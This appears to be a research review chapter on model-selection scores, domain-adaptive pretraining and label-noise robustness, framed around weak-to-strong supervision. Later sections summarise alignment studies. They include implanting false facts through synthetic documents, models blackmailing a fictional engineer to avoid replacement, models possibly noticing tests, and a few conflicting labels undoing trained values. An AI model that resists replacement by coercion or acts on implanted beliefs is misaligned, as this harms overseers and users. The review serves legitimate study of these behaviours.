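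The table shows their aggregate results. The two newer scores are NLEEP, which replaces LEEP's source classes with clusters found in the features, and GBC, which measures how much the classes overlap. The first two columns give the percentage of experiments in which each score was best. The last two give the average $\tau_w$ when ranking 100 tasks for one fixed model.

| Score | Choosing a source dataset (segmentation) | Choosing an architecture (classification) | One model, tasks with varying numbers of classes | One model, same number of classes |
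|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56% | 17% | −0.781 | 0.462 |
| NLEEP | 4% | 73% | 0.883 | 0.526 |
| GBC | 13% | 6% | 0.898 | 0.543 |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% | 0.876 | 0.424 |
| H-score | 18% | 3% | 0.179 | 0.250 |
| Number of classes | | | 0.866 | |

No score is best in every column, and NLEEP is worst in the first and best in the second. The third column uses the same design as Nguyen and colleagues' 200 tasks. Counting the classes does about as well there as the best scores, because tasks with more classes are harder. Much of LEEP's 0.94 was therefore probably due to the number of classes.

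Which score performs best also depends heavily on how success is measured. In image classification, NLEEP was best in 80% of experiments by $\tau_w$ and LogME in 8%. When Agostinelli and colleagues instead compared the accuracy of the top-scoring model with that of the best model available, LogME was best in 53% and NLEEP in 30%. The second measure is closer to what a developer cares about. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) also uses the gap to the best candidate to evaluate methods for selecting models that combine images and text.

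Small samples add more instability. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) points out that researchers often simulate scarce data by drawing a subset of a larger dataset with a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the result depends on the draw.

### Choosing among language models

LEEP doesn't carry over to language models directly, because next-token prediction has no fixed set of classes like ImageNet's. Nguyen and colleagues suggested turning the feature vector into a probability distribution. In *Evidence > Intuition*, Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2022) applied LEEP with the embedding dimensions in place of source classes and got low correlations that made little sense, which they suspected were caused by the large number of dimensions. One could also treat every possible next token as a source class. LEEP's predictor would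 then be a weighted sum of next-word probabilities, the same form as the classifiers in Saunshi and colleagues' theory.

LogME needs only features and labels, so it is easy to apply to different kinds of data. Kaichao You and colleagues compared its scores with the published accuracies of eight language models on seven tasks from GLUE, a set of English-language understanding tests. LogME's ranking matched the accuracy ranking exactly on three tasks, though some models had no published result for some tasks. It was 86 times faster than fine-tuning, compared with more than 3,000 times faster for images, because extracting features from text took much longer.

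Bassignana and colleagues ran a more controlled test with seven encoders (BERT-style models that turn text into vectors) and ten tasks, including topic classification and finding names in text. LogME correlated positively with final performance in 30 of 32 setups. With frozen encoders, the Pearson correlation was above 0.8 on eight of the ten tasks. Fine-tuning the whole encoder generally lowered the correlations because it changed the representations that LogME had scored.

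"Evidence > Intuition" reports that $\tau_w$, the rank correlation between LogME and fine-tuned performance, was above 0.41 in 20 of 32 setups. It concludes that in those setups the model with the higher LogME is the better choice 71% of the time. The odds were worse in the other 12. LogME still did better than 12 language-processing practitioners who ranked the same encoders. Their correlations ranged from −0.54 to 1.00, compared with −0.20 to 1.00 for LogME, and were negative three times as often.

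Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Determine the Most Powerful Pre-trained Language Model*, compared 14 methods on GLUE and found that the H-score generally performed well and took little computation. They first compressed the features because some methods depend heavily on the number of dimensions, and this probably helped the H-score. They tested only six candidate models, three of which were smaller versions distilled from the other three, so always ranking full-size models above distilled ones would have ordered many of the pairs correctly.

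### Large language models, 2025 and 2026

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *Occam's model*, define transferability as how easily training can make a model's representations separate the target classes, which is close to the few-label reading of salience. They report improvements in Kendall's $\tau$ of up to 32% over earlier scores. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) compares 23 scores on 16 datasets and favors a simple one, the accuracy of classifying each example by its nearest neighbors in feature space.

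Recent work on large language models mostly predicts fine-tuning results without scores computed from frozen features. One reason is the number of models. *ModelLens* (2026) notes that running even one forward pass for each of tens of thousands of models is infeasible, and predicts rankings from leaderboard results instead. Another reason is that most scores need a fixed set of labels, while people usually fine-tune large models to write text. *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2026) describes existing scores as hard to adapt to generative tasks, as Bai and colleagues did in 2023. Most weak-to-strong experiments avoid this problem because their tasks are yes-or-no questions or choices between two responses.

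Several groups now make forecasts from a short training run. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines statistics about the dataset with measurements from a brief standardized run. Across more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method predicted final performance better than extrapolating from early training.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, argue that a model's current ability may not be enough to predict how it will respond to training. If two models have identical benchmark scores but respond differently to the same training, a predictor that uses only those scores must make the same forecast for both, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the difference between their responses. They therefore put copies of each model through four short,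 standard training episodes and recorded how its scores changed in areas such as mathematics, code and reading. They used these changes to predict the model's response to other training.

Two predictors were fitted on some model families and tested on others. On GLM-4-9B, they had 71.8% and 78.3% less squared error than a prediction from benchmark scores alone, but one of them got the direction of change in science wrong for all 27 tested states of the model. On Granite-3.1-8B, the better predictor's typical error was 0.544, compared with 1.172 for benchmark scores. The predictors were not compared with LogME or the H-score, so we don't know how much of the information missing from benchmark scores a frozen-feature score would have captured.

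Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, still make their forecasts from activations, before any fine-tuning. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their score finds the features that fine-tuning is likely to shift and measures how those features relate to other domains. Its correlation with the actual performance changes in those domains was above 0.7. This is closer to what weak supervision needs, because the score forecasts what else will change when we train the model on a particular dataset.

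### Scoring concepts under weak labels

Transferability scores compare many models on one task with correct labels. In weak supervision the model is usually fixed, and we want to know which concepts it will learn from labels that are partly wrong.

Comparing concepts within one model is harder than comparing models on one task. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) points out that a LogME of 1 on some task is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores on that task. LogME also depends on the labels. If only 5% of answers are correct, a model that always predicts "incorrect" fits well, so LogME can be high for a concept that the student barely represents. The best analogue in Agostinelli and colleagues' experiments is the last column of the table, because yes-or-no concepts all have two classes. The highest average $\tau_w$ there was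 0.543, on image tasks with correct labels.

*Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) observes that LEEP, LogME and several other scores are of limited use when labels are scarce or noisy, and proposes a score that needs no labels. But a score computed only from the inputs has the same value for every concept defined on them, so it can compare students but not concepts. Xue and colleagues' label-free metric is designed for weak supervision and measures an overlap between the supervisor's and the student's representations.

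Nguyen and colleagues tested LEEP with noisy labels by changing each label to a wrong one with probability 0.15, in the setting with five classes and 50 images per class. LEEP's correlation with accuracy fell from 0.798 to 0.612 when they re-trained only the final classifier, and from 0.762 to 0.348 when they fine-tuned the whole model. They used one source model and one image dataset, so the size of the drop may not generalize, but 15% is a low error rate for a weak supervisor.

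Their errors were also random, while a weak supervisor's errors follow patterns that the student can learn. In the invented example, suppose the supervisor approves long answers and rejects short ones. It labels answers 1, 2 and 4 as correct and is right on four of the six. On feature 2 the approved answers all have the value 30 and the rejected ones −30, so this feature contributes 900/900 = 1. On feature 1 both groups average zero. The H-score is 1.00 with the supervisor's labels and 0.71 with the correct ones, so the student's features fit the supervisor's labels better. The score is highest for a student that would copy its supervisor perfectly.

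## More language-model training on task text before scarce labels

If a student scores poorly on a target concept, a developer can continue its language-model training on unlabeled task text before fine-tuning it on the labels. This is the simplest way to use such text, which is usually easy to get. Dai and Le pretrained on task text in 2015, and the model with the sentiment unit was trained only on reviews, but both models started from random weights. Later researchers started with a model already trained on general English, then trained it for a shorter second stage on the task text.

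### ULMFiT's middle stage

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, proposed a method called ULMFiT, which trains an LSTM in three stages:

1. Train it to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia.
2. Continue the same training on text from the target task, ignoring any labels.
3. Add a classifier on top and train on the labels.

In the second stage, each layer learns 2.6 times more slowly than the layer above it, and the overall learning rate rises briefly and then falls slowly. In the third stage, the layers start training one at a time, from the top down. These steps are meant to adapt the model without erasing what it learned from Wikipedia.

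Howard and Ruder tested the second stage by leaving it out. The table gives error rates on held-out examples for IMDb movie reviews, TREC-6 (5,500 questions sorted into six types) and AG (120,000 news articles sorted into four topics).

| Second stage | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped | 6.99% | 6.38% | 6.09% |
| Same learning rate for every layer | 5.86% | 6.54% | 5.61% |
| With both learning-rate adjustments | 5.00% | 5.69% | 5.38% |

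Those runs used nearly all the labels. With only 100 labeled IMDb reviews, and a second stage trained on just those reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from random weights on ten times as many labels. When the second stage also used 50,000 unlabeled reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained on 100 times as many labels. On AG, using 100,000 unlabeled articles raised this label multiple from 20 to 50. On TREC-6, where the questions are short and few, the extra text made little difference.

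The multiples look large partly because a network trained from random weights is a weak baseline. The rise from 10 to 100 times on IMDb is more informative, since both versions had the Wikipedia stage and the same 100 labels. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reran the published code on IMDb and got somewhat higher error rates, but still called the second stage one of the method's most important contributions.

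### Domain text and task text

By 2020, models had read far more than Wikipedia, and it was no longer obvious that a second stage would help. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested this on RoBERTa, a BERT-style model that learns to fill in hidden words and had trained on 160 gigabytes of varied English text. They compared two kinds of extra training:

- Domain-adaptive pretraining continues on a large body of text from the same field. They used 7.55 billion tokens of biomedical papers, 8.10 billion of computer science papers, 6.66 billion of news and 2.11 billion of Amazon reviews, and went through each once.
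- Task-adaptive pretraining continues on the task's own training texts, without the labels. These sets are small, so they went through each 100 times, hiding different words each time.

After either kind of extra training, they fine-tuned the whole model on the labels. As a control, they also adapted RoBERTa to a field unrelated to the task, such as computer science papers for the news tasks. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over five runs.

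| Task | Labels | No extra training | Right domain | Wrong domain | Task text | Right domain, then task text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt (chemical–protein relations) | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| RCT (roles of sentences in medical abstracts) | about 180,000 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| ACL-ARC (why one paper cites another) | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
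| SciERC (relations between scientific terms) | 3,219 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| HyperPartisan (partisan news) | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness (of product reviews) | 115,251 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 20,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

Further language-model training on text from the task's domain added an average of 5.0 points on the four tasks with fewer than 5,000 labels and 0.6 points on the other four. Some of these averages are unreliable. HyperPartisan, for example, has only 65 test articles, and its scores varied by about five points between runs.

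Extra training on text from the wrong domain lowered the score on five tasks, left it unchanged on Helpfulness, and raised it on the two computer science tasks, though by less than the right domain did. So extra training alone does not explain the gains. Text from the right field can also lower scores. When Gururangan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to the medical abstracts in RCT and then fine-tuned it on ChemProt, which is also biomedical, it scored 80.4, compared with 81.9 without adaptation.

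### The same task with 500 labels

The tasks with few labels differ from the others in many ways, so the comparison above can't separate the effect of label count from the effect of the task. In another experiment, Gururangan and colleagues separated the two by keeping 500 of RCT's labels and treating the rest of its training set as unlabeled text.

| Extra training before the 500 labels | Documents | Storage | F1 |
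|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 79.3 |
| The 500 labeled texts | 500 | 80 KB | 79.8 |
| Those texts plus similar ones from biomedical papers | 185,000 | 24 MB | 81.7 |
| Biomedical papers | 25 million | 47 GB | 82.5 |
| Biomedical papers, then the 500 texts | 25 million | 47 GB | 83.0 |
| RCT's unlabeled training set | 180,000 | 27 MB | 83.4 |
| Biomedical papers, then RCT's unlabeled training set | | | 83.8 |

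Extra language-model training on biomedical papers and then on task text added 3.7 points with 500 labels and 0.6 points with all of them. The gain with all the labels was smaller partly because the model already scored 87 without the extra training, versus 79 with 500 labels. But the extra training also closed a smaller share of the gap to a perfect score, about 5% with all the labels and 18% with 500.

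Task-adaptive pretraining on only the 500 labeled texts added half a point, which is within the noise. This matches the ULMFiT result on IMDb, where most of the benefit at 100 labels came from 50,000 unlabeled reviews. The benefit comes from having a lot of unlabeled text that closely resembles the task text. In weak supervision, such text is usually available because the developer has plenty of inputs and lacks only trustworthy labels.

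### What the extra training might change

As in Dai and Le's experiments, the final training on labels changed all of the weights, so these results don't show what the second stage did inside the model. At least three explanations are plausible, and each predicts a different pattern in the probing measures.

The model may form new features. RoBERTa's original training perhaps did little to make it distinguish a citation that supplies a method from one that gives background, and eight billion tokens of computer science papers might have taught it to. In that case, a linear probe trained on plentiful correct labels should do clearly better after adaptation, because before adaptation it could not have learned the distinction from any number of labels.

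Alternatively, adaptation may increase the variance of features that already exist. In the invented example of six chatbot answers, the correctness feature had a variance of 6.67 and the length feature 900, so correctness made up 0.7% of the total variance. If adaptation multiplied the correctness feature by ten, its share would rise to 43%. A probe with unlimited labels would do no better, but one with ten labels and an L2 penalty would find correctness much more easily. The few-label curve should therefore rise at small $n$ and barely change at large $n$. LogME should also rise, while the H-score should not change because it ignores scale.

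Adaptation may instead just make the text more familiar to the model. Jin and colleagues found that putting an irrelevant string before the input made concepts readable only at later layers, and specialist vocabulary or an odd format might disturb a model in a similar way. If so, adaptation would help with every concept we could define on those texts, including ones unrelated to the task, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Giving the unadapted model plain-English versions of the task texts should then produce much of the same gain.

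In Gururangan and colleagues' experiments, domain training lowered RoBERTa's loss on hidden words in every domain except news, which was part of its original training, and it did not improve results on AGNews, a news task. The loss fell by similar amounts on biomedical papers (0.33) and computer science papers (0.29), but the gains on the small tasks were 2.3 points in biomedicine and 3.5 and 12.4 points in computer science. Greater familiarity with the text may be necessary for a gain, but it does not predict the gain's size. The experiments covered only eight tasks, too few to support a stronger conclusion.

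Howard and Ruder came close to probing an adapted model when they trained only the last layer of the classifier. The error was 6.49% on IMDb, close to ULMFiT's 5.00%, but 16.09% on TREC-6, compared with ULMFiT's 5.69%. So after the second stage, a simple classifier could predict sentiment fairly well but question type poorly. They didn't repeat this without the second stage, so we can't tell whether adaptation had made either concept easier to predict. Gururangan and colleagues didn't compare probes or description lengths before and after adaptation either. The comparison would take little work, since it only requires running the procedures already described, once before adaptation and once after.

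There is some evidence that the mix of training text changes how a model represents a concept. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining. Models trained on more of it classified toxic text better, and their toxicity features were less entangled with other features. They also produced more toxic text at first, but this was easier to train out later. Too much toxic text seemed to reverse part of the benefit. These results support the first two explanations. However, the experiment changed the original pretraining mix, and a short second stage of training might not reorganize the representations in the same way.

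*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies models trained further on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, all supporting one false claim, such as a bad tip for baking cake. It finds readable traces of this training in the difference between a model's activations before and after. This shows that the activations move toward the subject of the documents, but not that a classifier would need fewer labels to learn a concept from those activations.

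### Forgetting, overfitting and compute

A model that trains on new text can lose what it learned from earlier text, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Howard and Ruder saw this in the third stage when they trained all layers on the labels at once. Error on IMDb was lowest after the first epoch (one pass through the data), then rose as the model overfitted and lost what it had learned in pretraining. With their precautions, the error stayed level or kept improving until late in training. Gururangan and colleagues always adapted to the domain before the task because they suspected the reverse order would make the model forget the task text, but they did not test this.

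Language models can overfit small corpora. On TREC-6, ordinary training in ULMFiT's second stage raised the error slightly, from 6.38% to 6.54%. Howard and Ruder ran that stage for only 15 epochs, though they could train longer on larger datasets. A language model without dropout (randomly switching off units during training) gave an error of 7.41%.

The amount of compute needed depends mostly on the choice of text. In the RCT experiment, adapting to the 500 labeled texts took 200 training steps, while adapting to all the biomedical papers took 12,500. Adapting to the 500 nearest neighbors of each labeled text, retrieved from those papers, took 9,000 steps but used only 24 megabytes of data, and it got within a point of using all the papers. However, a model adapted to a whole field can be reused, so each new task in that field needs only the short stage of adapting to its own text.

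### Training on documents about a desired behavior

Since 2025, AI developers and safety researchers have used a similar stage to get chat assistants to act on certain values when they can show them only a limited number of examples. Before training on those examples, they have another language model write thousands of articles, stories and textbook passages that describe the behavior, and train on these as if they were ordinary pretraining text. People call this synthetic document finetuning, or midtraining when it comes between pretraining and the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

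*Believe It or Not* (2025), which used the technique to implant false facts, found that the documents worked better when they were consistent with one another and stated the point directly. Whether they looked realistic or cited credible sources mattered much less. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that a fact taught through 10,000 documents held up better under user pushback than a fact supplied in the prompt, even after training that helped the model accept facts supplied that way.

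Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. In one version of the training data, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They asked each model to choose between two actions in scenarios involving deception, power-seeking and similar behavior. The base model trained without the synthetic documents picked the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with them. On questions from textbooks, for which they had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

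They then trained all the models further on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were 34% and 9%, so the same examples led to different behavior depending on what the model had read before. When the models read the documents mattered less. After the later training, models that read such documents throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that read them only in the last 1%. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added documents about compassion to Llama 3.1 8B after pretraining, suggests that late text may be more salient because the model learned it last, though the study's design can't test this.

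The documents lowered scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of that drop may be ordinary variation. The outcome measure is a bigger weakness, because a model's choice between two written options is weak evidence of what it would do with tools and a long task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, addresses that weakness. OpenAI researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, and then on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The documents still had the expected effect on the two-option questions, but the effect was smaller. The model scored no better on tests of autonomous work than one trained without the documents.

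The chat tests are more relevant to salience. The researchers also trained a version on documents in which the AI behaves badly. On most of the seven chat tests, the two versions scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained without either set of documents. The researchers suggest that either set may make alignment itself more salient, so that the model learns good behavior from fewer examples in later training. They did not measure salience, and they say the documents may also have made the model better at noticing a test.

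Anthropic got better results from different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the company's constitution for its assistant Claude and stories about AIs that behave admirably, followed by a small set of generic chat examples. The rate at which models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid replacement fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the documents were about blackmail. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Anthropic's reinforcement learning was aimed at harmless behavior and OpenAI's was not, which may explain much of the difference in their results. The same material taught the constitution's content less well when rewritten as chat exchanges. Anthropic was testing its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents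 work better.

### A few conflicting labels can undo the documents

None of these experiments varied the labels that came afterwards, which is what weak supervision requires. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) did so in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that ranks crews by qualifications and by how recently they had work, or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit.

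Both copies were then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either rule. On voyages where the rules disagreed, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, because the documents had influenced which rule each copy learned from the ambiguous labels.

The documents helped less with rules that the examples never showed. When every example followed the charter but none involved two of its seven clauses, the documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The effect also depended on the later training method. In another Gemma model, documents raised charter-following by 34 points when supervised fine-tuning followed and by 8 points when reinforcement learning followed.

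Then Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favor the rival rule. The charter-trained copy's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit-trained copy's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the charter-trained copy still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

Extra training on task text may not protect a student from a weak supervisor whose mistakes follow a rule the student can easily learn. The 164 changed examples all agreed with one rule, which fit the whole training set, while the charter fit only 98% of it. Random mistakes would fit neither rule. Even a supervisor with 95% accuracy mislabels more than 2% of its examples, but its mistakes do the same damage only to the extent that they follow such a rule.

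The charter was also new to the model, which had learned about it only from 190 million tokens of documents, whereas a large share of pretraining may support a concept like "this program works". Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in one simple setting, and they expect that frontier developers have better methods than the public ones they used.

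## Why pretrained models resist wrong labels

In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the few conflicting labels that undid the documents' effect all favored the same rival rule. Pretrained models cope much better with mistakes that follow no pattern. This suggests another explanation for weak-to-strong gains. The student may beat its supervisor because it learns the supervisor's mistakes slowly, and training ends before it has learned them all.

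### Random errors

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika trained image classifiers with a share of the training labels replaced by random ones. They varied the share from none to all in steps of a tenth and averaged the test error over the whole range. On CIFAR-10, the average error was 28.7% for networks that started from random weights and 15.9% for networks pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding errors were 55.4% and 39.1%. About 4.5 points of each CIFAR-10 figure are unavoidable, because at one end of the range every label is random and the error is 90% on the dataset's ten classes.

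The pretrained networks did not need to have seen the same categories. When the researchers removed the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and pretrained again, the average error was 14.5%. Pretraining also helped more than additional correct labels did. With one method that uses a small trusted set, a pretrained network with 5% trusted labels had an average error of 7.2%, while a network trained from random weights had 14.0% with 5% and 11.5% with 10%.

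The networks in these comparisons differed in more than their starting weights. The pretrained networks trained for 10 epochs, while the others trained for 100 epochs at a higher learning rate. Long training on wrong labels is itself harmful, so some of the benefit may come from pretrained networks needing less training. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect pretraining to help.

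In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) fine-tuned BERT to find names of people, places and organizations in news text, after randomly permuting up to half of the labels. Training went through three phases. In the first, accuracy rose quickly on both the training and validation sets. In the second, which lasted several epochs, accuracy hardly changed, and BERT kept giving the correct answer on the mislabeled words. In the third, BERT memorized the wrong labels and validation accuracy fell. With 30% of the labels wrong, performance in the second phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels.

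A BERT model with random starting weights had no second phase, and its accuracy on the mislabeled training examples rose steadily from the start. In a pretrained model, mislabeled examples keep a high training loss during the second phase, so the loss can be used to find them. Splitting the examples into two groups by loss after four epochs identified the wrong labels with an F1 score between 94% and 98%.

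The same resistance makes BERT slow to learn from rare examples that are correct. Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the training sentences containing one kind of name, and found that BERT needed about 25 such sentences to predict that kind at all and about 100 before its performance leveled off. Training seems to favor common patterns over rare ones, whether or not the rare ones are mistakes. A concept that shows up in only a few of a weak supervisor's labels may therefore have no effect on the student.

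### Errors that depend on the input

Real labeling mistakes usually depend on the text. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, compared random errors with those of an automatic labeler. They studied random errors in two English datasets, AG-News and IMDB, and automatic errors in Hausa and Yorùbá news headlines labeled by keyword rules. For example, the rule for the class "Africa" used a list of African countries and their capitals.

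The table shows accuracy on correctly labeled test data. Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that agreed best with noisy held-out labels. The last column is the implied PGR, calculated by treating the share of correct training labels as the supervisor's accuracy and the result with clean labels as the strong ceiling.

| Dataset | Errors | Wrong labels | Clean labels | Noisy labels, early stopping | Noisy labels, trained to the end | Implied PGR, early stopping |
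|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | random | 40% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 84.5% | 0.94 |
| AG-News | random | 70% | 94.4% | 85.5% | 43.8% | 0.86 |
| IMDB | random | 40% | 94.0% | 85.9% | 65.1% | 0.76 |
| Yorùbá | keyword rules | 33% | 74.5% | 64.7% | 63.9% | −0.26 |
| Hausa | keyword rules | 50% | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% | −0.08 |

BERT was far more accurate than its labels when their errors were random, but slightly less accurate than its labels when they were assigned by keyword. Early stopping nearly doubled accuracy on AG-News with 70% wrong labels but made no difference on Hausa. Choosing the stopping point with correct validation labels instead would have changed the Hausa and Yorùbá results by only 1 to 2 points.

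The training losses fit this pattern. With 70% random errors on AG-News, a threshold on the loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an ROC AUC above 0.9. With the keyword labels the AUC was much lower, so BERT learned the wrong labels about as fast as the right ones.

The comparison is confounded because the datasets differ in size and language. AG-News has 108,000 training articles, while Yorùbá has 1,340 headlines and Hausa 2,045. The Hausa labels are also unusually bad. For one class, "nigeria", wrong labels outnumber right ones, so even a student that learned each class from its most common examples would get that class wrong. Yorùbá doesn't have this problem, but its score still fell by about 10 points with a third of the labels wrong, whereas the AG-News score fell by 2 points with 40% wrong.

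Methods designed for noisy labels recovered little of the lost accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tried four, and the best gained less than 1.5 points on the keyword labels. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) tested others on the same data. The best of these trains two classifiers on top of one encoder and learns only from examples on which the two agree. It raised accuracy from 47.0% to 49.3% on Hausa and from 64.7% to 68.1% on Yorùbá, closing 7% and 29% of the gap to the accuracy reached with clean labels. Removing the examples with the highest loss, which should work well when errors are random, lowered accuracy on Yorùbá to 62.2%.

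### Why training fits some patterns first

A linear probe on frozen features shows why the type of error matters so much. Suppose we train the probe by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, starting from zero weights, and that the features are uncorrelated with mean zero. If feature $j$ has variance $\lambda_j$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, its weight after $t$ steps is

$$w_j(t) = \big(1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_j)^t\big)\, w_j^*$$

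where $w_j^*$ is the weight that fits the labels best. Every weight eventually gets there, but a feature with 100 times less variance takes about 100 times as many steps.

Suppose a weak supervisor labels 100 chatbot answers as correct (+1) or incorrect (−1) and is right about 80 of them. The student has two features. Feature 1 records whether the answer is correct. Feature 2 carries the rest of the information in the supervisor's labels, including which answers the supervisor misjudges.

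| Answers | Supervisor's label | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 correct | +1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 correct, misjudged | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 40 incorrect | −1 | −1 | −0.05 |
| 10 incorrect, misjudged | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Feature 1 has a variance of 1 and feature 2 a variance of 0.01. The weights 0.6 and 8 reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, so a student trained for long enough will copy every mistake. The table below shows training with a learning rate of 0.1. The middle columns show the student's scores for the correct answers, which should be positive.

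| Steps | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Score, judged rightly | Score, misjudged | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 200 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 5.06 | 0.85 | −0.41 | 80% |

The student gets every answer right until step 470, when the weight on feature 2 becomes large enough to reverse its score on the answers the supervisor mislabeled. From then on, it is exactly as accurate as its supervisor. Stopping training before step 470 gives a perfect student from labels that are 80% right. When only 60% of the labels are right, the student starts copying the supervisor's errors earlier, at step 183.

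If we swap the variances, so that feature 1 has 0.01 and feature 2 has 1, weight 2 grows quickly and the student copies the supervisor's mistakes from the first step. Its accuracy stays at 80%, so early stopping can't improve it. In this example, the student can outperform an 80%-accurate supervisor only if feature 2's variance is less than 37.5% of feature 1's.

Random errors behave like the first version. They are unrelated to the text's content, so to fit them the model must find a combination of many minor features that happens to single out the mislabeled examples. The keyword rules behave more like the swapped version, because a pretrained model has probably learned to distinguish headlines that name an African country from those that don't.

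Two papers prove the main steps of this explanation under particular assumptions. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2020), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping Is Provably Robust to Label Noise for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, showed that gradient descent essentially fits the correct labels in its early steps and needs many more steps to fit the wrong ones. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise*, studied networks pretrained to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. They proved that the few directions in which these representations vary most line up with the correct labels.

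The formula covers only a probe on fixed features. Fine-tuning the whole model also changes the features and their variances, so the real dynamics may differ.

### What weak supervisors' errors look like

A weak supervisor's mistakes are systematic, but more complex than a keyword rule. Students do learn these mistakes, which is why student accuracy often falls later in training. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, Burns and colleagues found that the fall often began well before the student had seen every training example once. Since the student had not yet seen any example twice, it was learning the supervisor's general pattern of errors rather than memorizing particular examples. When the gap was small, accuracy usually kept rising.

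Stopping training at the best point, as judged by correct test labels, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on the language benchmarks, compared with training to the end. The best-point figures are slightly too high because picking the highest of many noisy measurements favors lucky ones. Even at its best point, reward modeling stayed far below the language benchmarks, so overfitting explains only a small part of its poor result.

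Another way to detect copying is to measure student-supervisor agreement, the share of test examples on which the two give the same answer. On yes-or-no tasks, a student that copied none of the supervisor's mistakes would agree with it no more often than the supervisor is right. With naive fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often exceeded the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some of its mistakes.

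On the examples that the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often, even though they have more capacity to fit any set of labels. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least from limited data. In terms of the two-feature example, a small model's mistakes may lie in directions with little variance in a large model.

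One experiment tested this idea by controlling the supervisor's errors. The weak supervisor was a probe trained on only the first $k$ activations of a mid-sized model on SciQ, a set of science questions. The student was a probe on all the activations, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. It was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. When the student was instead trained on correct labels, with some flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, it was much more accurate than its labels.

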